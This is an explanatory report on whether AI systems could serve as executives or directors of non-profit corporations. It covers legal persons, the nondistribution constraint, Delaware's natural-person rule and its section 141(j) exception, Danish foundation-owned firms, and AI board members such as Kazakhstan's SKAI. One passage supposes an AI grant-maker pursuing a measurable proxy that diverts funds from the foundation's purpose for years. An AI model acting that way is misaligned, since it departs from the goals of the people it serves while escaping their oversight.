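# Can non-profit corporations be run by AI executives, and what legal structures would that require?

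## What is a non-profit corporation, and who runs it?

A non-profit corporation is a corporation that may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to the people who control it. Many American universities, hospitals, charities and grant-making foundations take this form. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) puts the number of US non-profits of all kinds at about 1.3 million. A non-profit corporation has no owners. A board of directors governs it, and officers such as a chief executive carry out the board's decisions. The directors often choose their own successors. Whether an AI system could do this work, and whether the law would recognise it as doing so, depends on rules that legislatures wrote with humans in mind. Those rules start from the idea that an organisation can itself be a legal person.

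### Legal persons

In law, a natural person is a human being, and a legal person is anything that can own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name, including humans and corporations. A foundation that signs a lease is the tenant, and it remains the tenant after every director who voted for the lease has retired or died.

Because a corporation is a separate legal person, it owns its own property. In *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, the legal scholars Hansmann and Kraakman (2000) argue that the "truly essential function" of organisational law is to shield an entity's assets from the personal creditors of its owners and managers. If a charity's director goes bankrupt, her creditors cannot claim the charity's endowment. Without that protection, donors and lenders would have to check the personal finances of everyone who runs the organisation.

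A corporation is a legal person, and creating one takes little more than filing a form. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the best-known American corporate statute, any person, partnership, association or corporation may file a certificate of incorporation with the state, alone or with others. The certificate gives the corporation's name, its registered office and agent in Delaware, its purpose ("any lawful act or activity" is enough) and the name and address of each filer. If the corporation has no stock, the certificate must state that. The Secretary of State may refuse a certificate that contains an error. Otherwise the office marks it "Filed", and the corporation exists from that date, perpetually unless the certificate sets an end date. The founders or first directors then meet to adopt bylaws (the corporation's internal rules) and fill the remaining posts.

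### Owners, board and officers

A business corporation has three layers of authority. Shares give shareholders a claim on profits and a vote in electing directors. The directors make up the board, which holds final authority. The Delaware Code puts the corporation's business and affairs under the board's direction and requires every director to be a natural person. Officers carry out the board's decisions. Delaware leaves their titles and duties almost entirely to the bylaws and the board. It requires only that there be enough officers to sign the corporation's documents and that one of them keep the minutes. The same person may hold several offices.

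Shareholders hold directors and officers accountable. Holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove a Delaware director, with or without cause. Shareholders can also sue directors and officers on the corporation's behalf and put proposals to a vote. Hwang and Lund point out that they have a financial reason to do so, because an overpaid executive leaves less for dividends. Much of corporate law relies on shareholders to keep down "agency costs", the economists' term for losses caused by self-serving or idle managers.

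A non-profit lacks the top layer because of what Hansmann (1981), in *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law*, named the "nondistribution constraint". The organisation may not distribute its net earnings to those who control it, such as its members, directors or officers. It may make a profit, but it has to keep the money and spend it on its purpose. It may also pay its managers reasonable compensation, and some non-profit executives earn a great deal. For public benefit corporations, the usual form for a Californian charity, the California Corporations Code section on distributions begins, "No corporation shall make any distribution."

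An ordinary share gives its holder both a vote and a claim on profits, a combination that the ban on distributing profits rules out. Delaware therefore has "nonstock" corporations, and treats one as non-profit when its members have no share in its profits and no right to distributions. But Michigan's non-profit statute covers corporations with shares and shareholders, as Carrier notes in *Articulating a duty of obedience in the nonprofit sector* (*Michigan Bar Journal*). The ban on distributions is a more reliable sign of a non-profit than the lack of stock.

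Some non-profits have members, meaning people with voting rights under the organisation's rules, who can elect the board much as shareholders would. Others have no members. Under section 5310 of the California Corporations Code, a corporation has no members unless its articles or bylaws provide for them. If it has none, decisions that would otherwise need the members' approval generally need only the board's. Delaware law has a similar effect. It expects a nonstock corporation to have members, but having none does not invalidate anything the corporation does. If the corporation's documents set no conditions of membership, Delaware treats whoever may vote for the board as the members, so where directors elect directors, the directors are the members.

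According to Hansmann, a non-profit's members may elect its board, the articles may give that power to some other named person or organisation, or the board may be "autonomous and self-perpetuating", with sitting directors filling each vacancy. Universities often mix these methods, with alumni electing some trustees and the board choosing the rest.

The example foundation is an invented American grant-maker with $50 million, three directors and 2,000 applications a year. It is a non-profit corporation without members, and its directors elect their own successors. Under Delaware's default rules, two directors make a quorum for a board of three, and a majority of those present decides. Any two directors who agree can therefore decide nearly everything, including who joins the board next, and there are no shareholders or members to vote them out.

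### Four legal forms

A founder can set money aside for a purpose without using a non-profit corporation. Hansmann observes that private foundations sometimes take the form of a charitable trust, in which trustees hold property for a charitable purpose and state trust law imposes the ban on payouts. In civil-law countries, mainly those of continental Europe, the foundation is a separate legal form. It is a legal person with assets, a purpose and a board, but no owners.

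Some of these European foundations control large companies. The Carlsberg Foundation holds the controlling interest in the Danish brewer, and Hwang and Lund cite a count of roughly 1,400 such "enterprise foundations" in Denmark. In the United States, the word "foundation" is a poor guide to legal form. In Delaware, it is one of the words that corporations in general can use to satisfy the naming rule, along with "company" and "club".

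The limited liability company, or LLC, is at the other end of the range. It has owners, whom the law confusingly also calls members. A private contract, the operating agreement, sets most of its internal rules. LLCs are normally businesses, but Carrier notes that Michigan allows non-profit LLCs, and that a non-profit LLC seeking federal tax exemption may have only other non-profits as members.

| Legal form | Who founds it | Who controls it | Who may receive the surplus | Who supervises it |
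|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit corporation | One or more incorporators, by filing a document with a state | A board, which members, named outsiders or the board itself may choose | Nobody who controls it; the money stays with the purpose | The state attorney general; also the federal tax authority if the body is tax-exempt |
| Charitable trust | A donor, by a trust document or a will | Trustees | Nobody who controls it; the money stays with the purpose | The state attorney general |
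| Civil-law foundation | A founder who endows it for a stated purpose | A board, often self-perpetuating | Whoever or whatever the stated purpose names | Varies by country; often a public authority |
| LLC | One or more members, by filing a document with a state | The members, or managers they appoint | The members, as the operating agreement provides | Mainly the members themselves, through the agreement and the courts |

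### Non-profit status and tax exemption

Non-profit status comes from state law, while exemption from federal income tax comes from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. The IRS's *Frequently asked questions about applying for tax exemption* state that non-profit status does not automatically bring tax exemption. Most organisations have to apply, and the IRS requires a would-be charity's articles to contain certain provisions. A body that never applied, or that lost its exemption, could still be a valid non-profit corporation under state law. To be tax-exempt, a non-profit with an unusual leadership arrangement therefore has to satisfy both state law and the IRS's rules.

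The IRS's *EO operational requirements* classes every organisation under section 501(c)(3), the federal tax exemption for charities, as either a public charity or a private foundation. Public charities get more of their money from the general public or from government. A family or small group typically controls a private foundation, which gets its money from a few large gifts and from investment income. According to the IRS's *Life cycle of a public charity/private foundation*, most private foundations chiefly make grants to other organisations and to individuals and do not run their own programmes. With some exceptions, the IRS presumes that a new charity is a private foundation unless the charity notifies it otherwise, generally within 27 months of the end of the month in which the charity was organised.

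The example foundation is a private foundation under this scheme. According to *IRS Charity Classification*, a guide from the legal self-help publisher Nolo, private foundations pay excise taxes that public charities do not, and their donors face tighter limits on deductions. The foundation is also among the non-profits that outsiders watch least. A hospital's patients or a membership charity's subscribers may notice if it gets worse, but a foundation living on its endowment hears mostly from people who want a grant.

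### What directors and officers owe

Because a non-profit has no owners to supervise its directors and officers, their legal duties matter a great deal. They owe fiduciary duties to the corporation, so they must use their powers for its benefit and not their own. The duty of care requires the attention that an ordinarily prudent person would give in similar circumstances. A director who votes on a large investment without reading the papers risks breaching it. The duty of loyalty forbids directors and officers to put their own interests ahead of the corporation's, as a director does when she steers a contract to her own firm on inflated terms. The Delaware Code lets a certificate of incorporation excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

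Directors' care and loyalty do much to protect shareholders in a business, because the shareholders mostly want the same thing. A non-profit can stray from its purpose even when its directors are careful and honest. Carrier gives the example of a charity that helps students from one area pay for college. New directors turn its money towards a college they favour, and students the founder meant to help lose out, though the directors may not have been dishonest or careless.

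Some authorities also recognise a duty of obedience for such cases. It requires directors to follow the purposes in the founding documents unless they change them through the proper amendment procedure. In *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hospital v. Spitzer* (1999), a New York court described it as a requirement to "be faithful to the purposes and goals of the organization", and Georgia's highest court quoted the passage in 2005. Pennsylvania has a similar statute on how non-profits spend their funds. Michigan's courts have hardly mentioned the duty. Carrier would like Michigan law to include it, but concedes that it is unclear whether good faith or loyalty already requires the same thing.

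An AI system that chose grants using a measurable proxy for the foundation's purpose could divert money from that purpose year after year, even if every director acted honestly. In a state that has no duty of obedience, a challenger would have to argue that the diversion resulted from carelessness or disloyalty, when it might have resulted from neither.

### Why non-profits exist

Owners are useful in disciplining managers, so it is odd that anyone founds an organisation without them. The leading economic explanation is "contract failure", which Hansmann set out in 1980 and restated in his 1981 article. In most markets, buyers can compare products, agree on terms and check that they got what they paid for. When they can't, a seller with owners to enrich has both the opportunity and the motive to cheat.

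Hansmann's clearest example is CARE, the relief charity. Suppose a profit-seeking rival offered to deliver a hundred pounds of dried milk to hungry children in Africa for ten dollars. The donor will never meet the children and has no simple way to learn whether the milk arrived, so the firm's owners could send less, or none, and keep the difference. Those who run a non-profit can keep no more than reasonable pay, so they have less reason to skimp, and a sensible donor prefers the non-profit. Hansmann applied the same reasoning to listener-supported radio, where a contributor cannot see what her own gift added, and to nursing homes, whose patients are often too ill to judge their care. He accepted that organisations without a profit motive may be less efficient, but thought the gain in trust was worth it for some services.

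American hospitals roughly fit the theory of contract failure, since only 1,214 of 6,093 are for-profit, according to Hwang and Lund. The theory is a poor fit for the non-profit foundations that own or control makers of car parts, furniture, beer and chocolate, because customers can judge these products for themselves. Hwang and Lund conclude that something besides contract failure must keep such organisations going. They propose that a sincere and specific purpose serves some of the functions of shareholders by giving managers a goal, motivating staff, and giving customers and employees a standard to hold the organisation to.

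They also cite research showing that about 0.9 per cent of for-profit hospitals close each year, compared with about 0.2 per cent of non-profit ones. This is evidence that non-profits last, but weaker evidence that they are well managed, since an organisation without owners may also survive when it ought to close.

In *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, Ellman (1982) objected that Hansmann had failed to distinguish donors from customers. Ellman argued that contract failure helps to explain organisations that depend on donations, but that those serving their own customers exist to solve a different problem. Contract failure still helps to explain the example foundation, because its money came from a donor who cannot check each grant.

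A later article, *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), in the *American Business Law Journal*, disputes the underlying claim that non-profits are generally more trustworthy. It argues that managers want leisure as well as income, and that poor work saves them effort whether or not the organization may distribute its profits. An untrustworthy provider can adopt the non-profit form as easily as an honest one, so the form is a poor signal of quality. The argument is theoretical, but it identifies a real limit of the ban on distributing profits, which does not stop managers from putting in less effort.

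That limit matters more when software manages the non-profit. An AI executive, meaning an AI system that does the work of a chief executive or other officer, has no obvious use for a dividend, so the temptation that Hansmann's theory addresses may be absent. Its supplier can still profit, however, because a non-profit may lawfully pay reasonable fees for services. The non-distribution constraint also doesn't protect donors or applicants if the system chooses grants badly in ways that neither group can detect.

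## Must a corporation have human owners?

A corporation does not need owners, human or otherwise. Iwai recounts in *Persons, Things and Corporations* (1999) that the corporate form in medieval Europe mostly served guilds, towns, monasteries and universities, and that the shareholder-owned business came later. American law still allows a corporation to exist without owners, and ownerless foundations in northern Europe control some very large companies.

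### What a shareholder owns

Iwai, an economist, begins with the example of a shareholder who takes a gadget from her own company's factory. This is theft because the gadget belongs to the corporation. An incorporated business therefore involves two ownership relations: the shareholders own the corporation, and the corporation owns the assets. Lenders, landlords and customers rely on the corporation's ownership of the assets. If the shareholders disappeared, the corporation would still have its property, and its creditors could still enforce its contracts.

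A share normally carries a right to part of the surplus, a vote in board elections, and the freedom to sell the share. Even an ordinary business can grant some of these rights without the others. Under the Delaware Code, a class of stock may have "full or limited, or no voting powers". A nonstock corporation may likewise give some members no vote, or a vote on only one kind of transaction.

In the example foundation, nobody has a right to the surplus. If its $50 million earns $3 million in a year and it spends $2.5 million on grants and running costs, the remaining $500,000 stays in the endowment. The three directors have the right to appoint the board, so they choose their own successors. They also decide whether the foundation should close. Under the Delaware Code's *Dissolution of nonstock corporation; procedure* (2024), the governing body carries out a dissolution, and members vote on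 it only if they elect that body or if the certificate or bylaws give them a vote.

Delaware law treats shares as personal property that the holder can transfer, but the foundation has no shares to sell. Its directors may sell its investments or its office, but the proceeds go to the foundation.

Iwai describes how a corporate raider looks for a company whose shares cost less than its assets would be worth under better managers. The raider borrows against those assets, offers the shareholders a premium, and uses the new majority to replace the managers. Some economists think the threat of such a takeover keeps managers honest. Nobody can take over the example foundation this way, however badly its chief executive performs, and the same would be true if the chief executive were an AI system.

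### Corporations without members

Before 2010, Delaware's statute did not explicitly require non-profits to have members, according to the law firm Proskauer's guide *Recent Changes in Delaware Law Governing Not for Profit Corporations* (2011). The state's Division of Corporations accepted that a nonstock corporation could have no members if its bylaws allowed it.

The 2010 amendments introduced a requirement in Section 102(a)(4) of the Delaware Code that nonstock corporations "shall have members", but the same sentence provides that "failure to have members shall not affect otherwise valid corporate acts". The failure also does not dissolve the corporation or forfeit its existence. A foundation without members could therefore still make grants and sign leases.

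Under Delaware's fallback rule, the example foundation's directors would count as its members, but this membership would give them no claim on its money and no stake they could sell. In California, the foundation would have no members by default. Neither state requires a non-profit to have a human owner.

### Businesses that foundations own

A grant-making charity might do without owners only because it has little to manage. Large companies are a harder case, and Denmark has the most evidence on them. Thomsen (2018), in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, listed the country's three largest companies as the drug maker Novo Nordisk, the shipping group A.P. Møller-Maersk and the brewer Carlsberg, all of which were controlled by foundations. Thomsen estimated that foundation-owned companies accounted for 5 per cent of Danish employment, 10 per cent of value added, half of research and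 development and 70 per cent of stock market value.

The structure usually starts with an entrepreneur who wants the company to outlast her. She sets up a foundation, writes its charter and gives it her shares. The gift is irrevocable, and the foundation cannot return the endowment to her or her family. Its charter typically combines the business goal of maintaining and developing the company with a charitable goal funded by the company's dividends.

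The company's board then runs the business, while the foundation's board, which usually elects its own members, votes the shares. At a minimum, the foundation's board appoints the company's directors, in co-operation with any minority investors, and ratifies mergers and new issues of capital. Most foundation boards also want to approve the overall strategy and the choice of chief executive. The two boards can have the same members or be completely separate.

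A foundation can raise money from outside investors and keep control by issuing two classes of stock. Suppose a company has 100 A shares with ten votes each and 300 B shares with one vote each. A foundation that keeps all the A shares has a quarter of the capital but 1,000 of the 1,300 votes, or about 77 per cent. Many Danish companies adopted such structures, although Thomsen notes that institutional investors have since refused to buy new dual-class issues.

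At the top of such a company's ownership chain is a foundation with a charter and a self-electing board. A public regulator, the Danish Foundation Authority, checks that foundations obey the law and their charters. It cannot overrule a business decision, but it must approve changes to the charter and any extraordinary transaction that might endanger the foundation's purpose. It can also replace a foundation's board, though it seldom does.

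*Enterprise Foundations*, by Thomsen and Kavadis, lists Bosch, Rolex, Ikea, Hershey and the Tata Group among the companies that foundations ultimately own. Such ownership is rare in Britain and the United States, and US federal tax law limits how much of a business a private foundation may hold.

A purpose trust can do a similar job. It has a stated aim instead of beneficiaries, who in an ordinary private trust can go to court if the trustees misuse the property. In 2022 the Chouinard family, which owned the American outdoor-clothing company Patagonia, gave all the voting shares, 2 per cent of the total, to a new Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98 per cent, which carry no votes, went to the Holdfast Collective, a non-profit that supports environmental causes. This separated the right to appoint the board from the right to the surplus, and no individual now owns either. The trustees must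 still vote the trust's shares.

### How foundation-owned companies perform

Standard economic theory predicts that these companies should do badly. Nobody at the top gets richer when profits rise, no raider can remove a poor manager, and the foundation has most of its wealth in one firm. The foundation's board answers "essentially to no one but themselves", as Thomsen puts it.

The studies mostly do not find the expected harm to performance. In early work on the 300 largest non-financial companies in Denmark between 1982 and 1992, Thomsen found no significant difference in return on assets, return on equity or sales growth between foundation-owned firms and those owned by investors or families. Thomsen and Rose later studied 171 companies on the Copenhagen Stock Exchange from 1996 to 1999, including twenty controlled by foundations. Those twenty did as well as the rest on risk-adjusted stock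 returns, accounting returns and market value relative to assets.

The performance of foundation-owned companies seems to depend on their size and whether they are listed on a stock market. Børsting and colleagues studied all Danish foundation-owned companies from 2000 to 2012, including many small ones that earlier work had left out. On a simple average, these companies had lower returns on assets and slower sales growth than others, but higher productivity. The large ones did better than other large firms, while the small ones did worse than other small firms. Hansmann and Thomsen compared Danish and Swedish companies with listed Nordic firms from 2003 to 2009 and found that listed foundation-owned companies were more profitable than their peers and unlisted ones less profitable. Outside investors may help explain this, although Thomsen had rejected monitoring by minority investors as the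 reason for foundation-owned firms' good results in an earlier study.

The findings on risk are more consistent. Foundation-owned companies borrow less and have steadier earnings. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 of them with about 50,000 other Danish firms from 2003 to 2012. Equity financed 52 per cent of assets in the average foundation-owned firm, against 42 per cent in the others. About 1.5 per cent of the foundation-owned firms closed or merged into another company, compared with 2.8 per cent of the others.

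The average foundation-owned firm had 817 employees, while the average firm had only 38, so the researchers ran separate comparisons among large firms. Foundation-owned firms still had a lower closure rate. The difference was not statistically significant against family-owned firms alone, although foundation-owned firms still did better on a separate estimate of survival by age. They also replaced their managers less often, after the researchers adjusted for the number of managers at each firm. The researchers count this as a sign of long-term thinking, but a board that answers to nobody might also be slow to dismiss a bad manager.

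Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* reports Thomsen's finding that industrial foundations live five times longer than other types of companies. This is partly because, under Danish law, such a foundation normally ends only in bankruptcy. But in a 1999 study, Thomsen found that as foundation-owned firms aged, their performance declined relative to that of other firms.

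This research shows that large businesses can stay competitive for decades under a controlling owner that itself has no owners, but it does not prove that foundation ownership causes good results. Most of these companies have had the same owner for decades, so researchers rarely see what happens when a similar firm changes to a different type of owner. Founders may also be more likely to transfer a company to a foundation when it is already strong.

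The Danish record is weaker evidence for organisations with AI managers, because Thomsen's explanations for the good results depend largely on the people involved. Foundation directors identify with the company, enjoy the prestige of running a successful one, care about their reputations and face legal liability if they breach their duties. Northern Europe also has high trust and little corruption. An AI system might pursue a foundation's purpose faithfully for other reasons, but the Danish record cannot show this, because humans sat on all the boards. The companies also faced pressure from customers who could go elsewhere, which the example foundation does not.

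In some Danish foundations, outsiders such as the founding family or a learned academy appoint board members. Thomsen reports no difference in performance between these foundations and those whose boards elect themselves. If anything, the self-electing boards did slightly better financially. The lack of outsiders to choose a non-profit's directors may therefore be less harmful than one might expect, at least when the directors are human and a regulator supervises them.

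### The corporation that bought itself

In his 1986 book *Rights, Persons, and Organizations*, the legal philosopher Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company with no owners or human managers. As Reyes (2021) retells it in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, an entrepreneur named Rupert Personless and several partners set up the Personless Corporation to make small widgets. The company grows, sells shares to the public and passes to professional managers as its founders retire. It then buys back all its outstanding stock. Finally, it dismisses its employees and gives computers all management powers.

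Dan-Cohen argued that none of this changes the corporation's legal position "in any important way". It can still enforce its contracts and property rights, and it still has to do what it promised. In the story, it also keeps supporting political candidates and giving to local charities. Dan-Cohen was criticising the habit of thinking about corporations as if they were people. He suggested the "intelligent machine" as a better metaphor because it would make lawyers look at how an organisation actually works.

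The story is a thought experiment, but each step can be compared with current law. The first difficulty is the buyback. The Delaware Code generally lets a corporation buy its own shares only out of surplus, the amount by which its net assets exceed its stated capital. A company with net assets of $10 million and stated capital of $10,000 could spend at most $9.99 million, so its shareholders would together have to accept slightly less than the company's net assets.

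Delaware also distinguishes a purchase from a redemption, in which the company takes back shares on terms already in its certificate. A redemption must leave at least one share with full voting powers outstanding, except at certain investment funds and licensed businesses. That condition does not mention purchases from willing sellers, so on the wording alone a company might be able to buy its last share. Its directors would be taking a personal risk, because they are liable for the full amount for six years if they wilfully or negligently break the limits on buying stock.

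In Delaware, a corporation that acquired all its own shares would have no stockholder able to elect a board, because shares it holds in itself cannot vote or count towards a quorum. Iwai notes that under the American Bar Association's model statute, reacquired shares go back to being authorised but unissued, so the corporation would not own them.

Dismissing the workforce is less of a problem, because corporate law does not require a company to have employees beyond its few officers. Dan-Cohen was right that a corporation's contracts and property don't depend on who manages it, but the Personless Corporation could not transfer all its management to computers under Delaware law, which requires every director to be a natural person.

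The legal scholar Elizabeth Pollman objected in 2011 that a corporation without human involvement seemed implausible. Reyes replies that blockchain software and machine learning have since made something close to it possible. This technical progress addresses her objection, but it does not remove the rule about directors.

### Companies that own each other

Dan-Cohen called his corporation ownerless, but Iwai thinks a corporation that holds its own shares owns itself, and so comes closer than any other to being a full legal person. They disagree about how to describe such a corporation, and Iwai accepts that direct self-ownership is unavailable in practice. When he wrote, many countries restricted share buybacks, and those that allowed them generally removed the voting rights from the repurchased shares.

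Iwai proposes a way round this, in which companies A and B each hold 60 per cent of the other. Each then owns itself indirectly, and no human has a controlling stake in either. Delaware's rule covers this arrangement. If A holds a majority of the voting shares in B, B cannot vote its shares in A, and vice versa. On a straightforward reading, neither company could vote its 60 per cent, and the minority shareholders would elect both boards. When Iwai wrote, French law went further by barring a company from holding shares in another that owned more than 10 per cent of it.

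Iwai's answer is to add more companies. If twelve companies each hold 5 per cent of every other, then 55 per cent of each company is held by the other eleven. With fifty-two companies, holdings of 1 per cent are enough. No company comes near a majority of any other, so Delaware's majority test would not apply. Delaware might still bar the shares from voting, because it also disqualifies shares held by an entity that the issuing company "otherwise" controls, directly or indirectly. In *Speiser v. Baker* (1987), a Delaware court had to decide whether a loop of holdings among several companies broke the voting rule.

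Even if a ring of twelve companies survived a challenge, each company would still need directors to decide how to vote the shares it holds, so the twelve boards would in effect elect one another. Iwai grants in an aside that a corporation can act only through "flesh and blood human beings", and he goes on to argue that managers' fiduciary duties to the corporation should be essentially mandatory.

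The example foundation already has no owners, which is the result Iwai's ring and Dan-Cohen's buyback were meant to achieve. It has no shares to repurchase or shareholders to remove, and its founder only had to file an ordinary certificate to set it up this way. The founder could not have filled the three board seats with software, however, because Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, even though it does not require the corporation to have owners.

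## Can an AI system be a director?

Under current American law, an AI system cannot be a director of an ordinary corporation because the states require directors to be human. Delaware leaves some doubt about non-profits, since one clause of its statute lets a nonstock corporation's certificate of incorporation depart from the usual management structure. Some other countries let a company serve as a director, but this does not make software eligible. Kazakhstan's government gave an AI system a board seat and a vote in 2025, although the country's company law requires directors to be natural persons.

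### The natural-person rule

Section 141(b) of the Delaware Code requires a board to consist of one or more directors, "each of whom shall be a natural person". The American Bar Association's Model Business Corporation Act and Model Nonprofit Corporation Act, which many state legislatures copy, similarly require each director to be an "individual".

State non-profit statutes follow the model closely. Under the Revised Code of Washington's *Qualification of directors* (2021), a non-profit's director "must be an individual". Under the Iowa Code's *Qualifications of directors* (2024), "all directors of a corporation must be individuals". Both states let the articles or bylaws prescribe "other qualifications", so a founder may add conditions such as living in the state or holding a medical degree. Neither section lets a founder waive the requirement that directors be human.

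Section 164 of California's Corporations Code, quoted in the National Law Review's *Can A Corporation Be An Officer?* (2017), defines a business corporation's directors as natural persons. Section 5047 has a similar definition for non-profits. Giving the software another title, such as "governor", would not avoid this requirement, because the corporation would still need a board of natural persons. Section 5047 also excludes anyone who has no vote on the governing body, so a non-voting adviser is not a director of a Californian non-profit, even if the bylaws call it one.

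Nevada requires directors to be natural persons who are at least 18. A National Law Review post quotes the legal scholar Stephen Bainbridge, who wrote that American state corporation law "uniformly" limits directorships to natural persons. The post supports his claim for California and Nevada but does not survey every state.

So far, the natural-person rule has mostly kept companies off boards. American statutes generally define "person" to include corporations, so a law that let any "person" be a director would admit corporations but not AI systems, which are not legal persons of any kind. Deleting the word "natural" from Delaware's section 141(b), for example, would have this effect.

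### Delaware's exception for nonstock corporations

Section 141(j) of the Delaware Code applies only to nonstock corporations, such as the example foundation. It allows the certificate of incorporation to provide that the corporation's affairs "shall be managed in a manner different from that provided in this section". The rest of section 141 then applies except where the certificate provides otherwise.

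The natural-person rule is part of section 141. A business corporation cannot opt out of it, but on a literal reading a nonstock corporation can. Suppose the example foundation's certificate provided that it would have no board and that a named AI system would decide all grants and investments. The founder could argue that this is a different manner of management, and that the certificate therefore replaces the natural-person rule along with the rest of the section.

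An opponent could also rely on the wording. "Manner" more naturally describes how a body makes decisions than what may sit on it, and the clause directly follows a rule about quorums. Section 141(j) also assumes that a nonstock corporation has a "governing body" with members. If software were the whole governing body, nobody on it could owe fiduciary duties or be sued for breaching them. Under Delaware's fallback rule on membership, a system that chose its own successor would count as a member, although it cannot hold a member's rights.

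On a third reading, between these two, the certificate might be able to give management to another legal person, so that a parent charity could run a subsidiary directly without a separate board. Section 141(a) gives this reading some support because it lets any corporation's certificate transfer the board's powers, but only to "such person or persons" as the certificate names. That phrase covers a parent charity but not an AI system. The founder could reply that section 141(a) is also part of the section that a nonstock certificate may displace.

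The US Justice Department cited Section 141(j) in a dispute over whether the directors of RFE/RL, a non-profit corporation, could leave the selection of new directors to the US President. According to an opinion on Delaware law, the state's courts would forbid this by extending a doctrine from business corporations. The department observed that different law governs non-profits, and quoted the section's clause on managing them in a different manner. Its argument suggests that the clause has some breadth, but the dispute concerned human directors.

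Delaware's 2010 amendments clarified the law on nonstock corporations but did not settle whether the natural-person rule applies to them. According to *The 2010 Nonstock Amendments to Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2020), it had long been difficult to tell which parts of the statute applied to these corporations. The amendments added section 114, a "translator" that identifies those parts. However, section 141 has its own translation in subsection (j), which does not mention the natural-person rule.

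No court appears to have ruled on whether a certificate can use section 141(j) to install a non-human governing body. The Secretary of State might accept such a certificate for filing, but that would not make the clause valid. If a court later struck out the clause, the ordinary rules would apply, and the foundation would have spent years making grants without a lawful board. The argument is plausible enough for a test case, but a founder with $50 million at stake would be unwise to rely on it.

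### Companies as directors

In the United Kingdom, the Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person. Other companies may fill the remaining seats. Parliament passed a general ban on corporate directors in 2015, but no government brought it into force in the following decade. The Astana International Financial Centre, a zone in Kazakhstan's capital with its own commercial law, also allows legal entities to be directors (Ospanov, 2025, *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*), although Kazakhstan's ordinary company law does not.

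A company can take a board seat because it is a legal person. It can accept the appointment, owe duties to the company it directs, and pay damages if it breaches them. A human speaks and votes for it at meetings. An AI system can produce a recommendation or cast an electronic vote, but it is not a legal person, so it cannot accept an appointment or owe a duty.

An AI system might still control a corporate director. Suppose the example foundation were a British charitable company with one human director and two corporate ones, and both corporate directors always voted as an AI system recommended. They could outvote the human every time. Each corporate director, if British, would need at least one human director of its own, and those humans would be responsible for the decision to follow the system. The British rule therefore guarantees that each company has a responsible human, but not that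 humans make the decisions.

### When an unqualified director votes

A foundation might ignore the natural-person rule, or rely on section 141(j) and lose in court. Suppose the example foundation has two human directors, Ana and Ben, and gives its third seat to an AI system. If a court later holds that the system was never a director, which of the board's decisions are still valid?

The results below use Delaware's default quorum of two and assume that the bylaws fix the board at three, so the empty seat still counts when a court calculates the quorum. The board can act without a meeting only if every director consents.

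| What happened | Result if the AI system is a director | Result if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben vote for a grant, and the system votes against | Passes, 2 to 1 | Passes, 2 to 0 |
| Ana and the system vote for a grant, and Ben votes against | Passes, 2 to 1 | Fails, 1 to 1 |
| Ana and the system meet without Ben and approve a grant | Passes, 2 to 0 | No quorum, so no valid decision |
| Ana and Ben consent to a grant without a meeting, and the system withholds consent | Fails | Passes |

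The system's vote matters only when the two humans disagree or one is away, and those are the decisions most likely to be invalid. The last row shows the opposite problem, in which the foundation wrongly turns down an applicant because it counted an objection with no legal effect.

American courts often protect outsiders through the doctrine of de facto directors. If someone acts as a director under an appointment that turns out to be defective, the corporation usually cannot use the defect to avoid its obligations to people who dealt with it in good faith. Section 161 of the British Companies Act similarly upholds the acts of "a person acting as a director" even if a defect in the appointment is discovered afterwards. In *Morris v Kanssen* (1946), the House of Lords held that an earlier version of this rule applied to defective appointments but not where no appointment had been made.

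These protections fit an AI director badly. They developed for people who appeared to be directors, and the British statute covers only the acts of a "person". They also work best when the defect is hidden, and someone dealing with a foundation that advertises its AI director will find it harder to claim they didn't know about it.

The foundation could often fix the problem itself. Ana and Ben could vote again without counting the system, or the foundation could use Delaware's procedure for ratifying defective corporate acts. Neither remedy would validate a grant on which Ana and Ben disagreed, because without the system's vote there was never a majority for it.

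### The first AI systems in the boardroom

Companies have announced AI board members since 2014, when the Hong Kong venture capital firm Deep Knowledge Ventures gave a seat to VITAL, a program that assessed biotechnology investments. The firm said VITAL had an equal vote, but Hong Kong law did not recognise the program as a director, and in practice it was closer to an observer. International Holding Company, an investment group listed in Abu Dhabi, chose a more careful title in 2024, when it made Aiden Insight, a product of the technology company G42, an AI board observer. According to Ospanov, Aiden follows discussions live, picks out themes and offers analysis. An observer has no vote, so the arrangement raises few of the problems above.

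Kazakhstan went further by putting an AI system on the board of its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna. The system, called SKAI (short for Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence), joined on 26 September 2025, according to the fund's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. Samruk-Kazyna is a joint-stock company that owns much of the country's oil, uranium, rail, power and telecommunications industry. It managed about $88 billion in assets at the end of 2025, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Samruk-Kazyna*. The government is its only shareholder, and the prime minister chairs the board.

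Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced SKAI as a "digital independent member" of the fund's board, with voting rights. SKAI runs on Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model, and draws on internal and external regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. The fund's telecommunications company hosts it on a supercomputer in Kazakhstan so that board papers stay in the country. Marabai (2025) reported in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that SKAI's vote would extend to strategic and financial questions.

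*Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025) is the government's account of SKAI's first meeting. The board was reviewing the first nine months of the year, and SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from Kazakh producers had risen by 75 per cent, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge. It also forecast that the fund would comfortably exceed its purchasing plan for the year, partly because of a deal for locomotives. A competent analyst could do this work without a board seat. The account does not mention SKAI's votes, but *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) quotes the fund's chief executive as saying that SKAI "voted on all the items".

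SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held between its election and the end of 2025. The board had seven human directors in late December, so if all of them voted, SKAI's vote could at most have turned a four-to-three decision into a tie.

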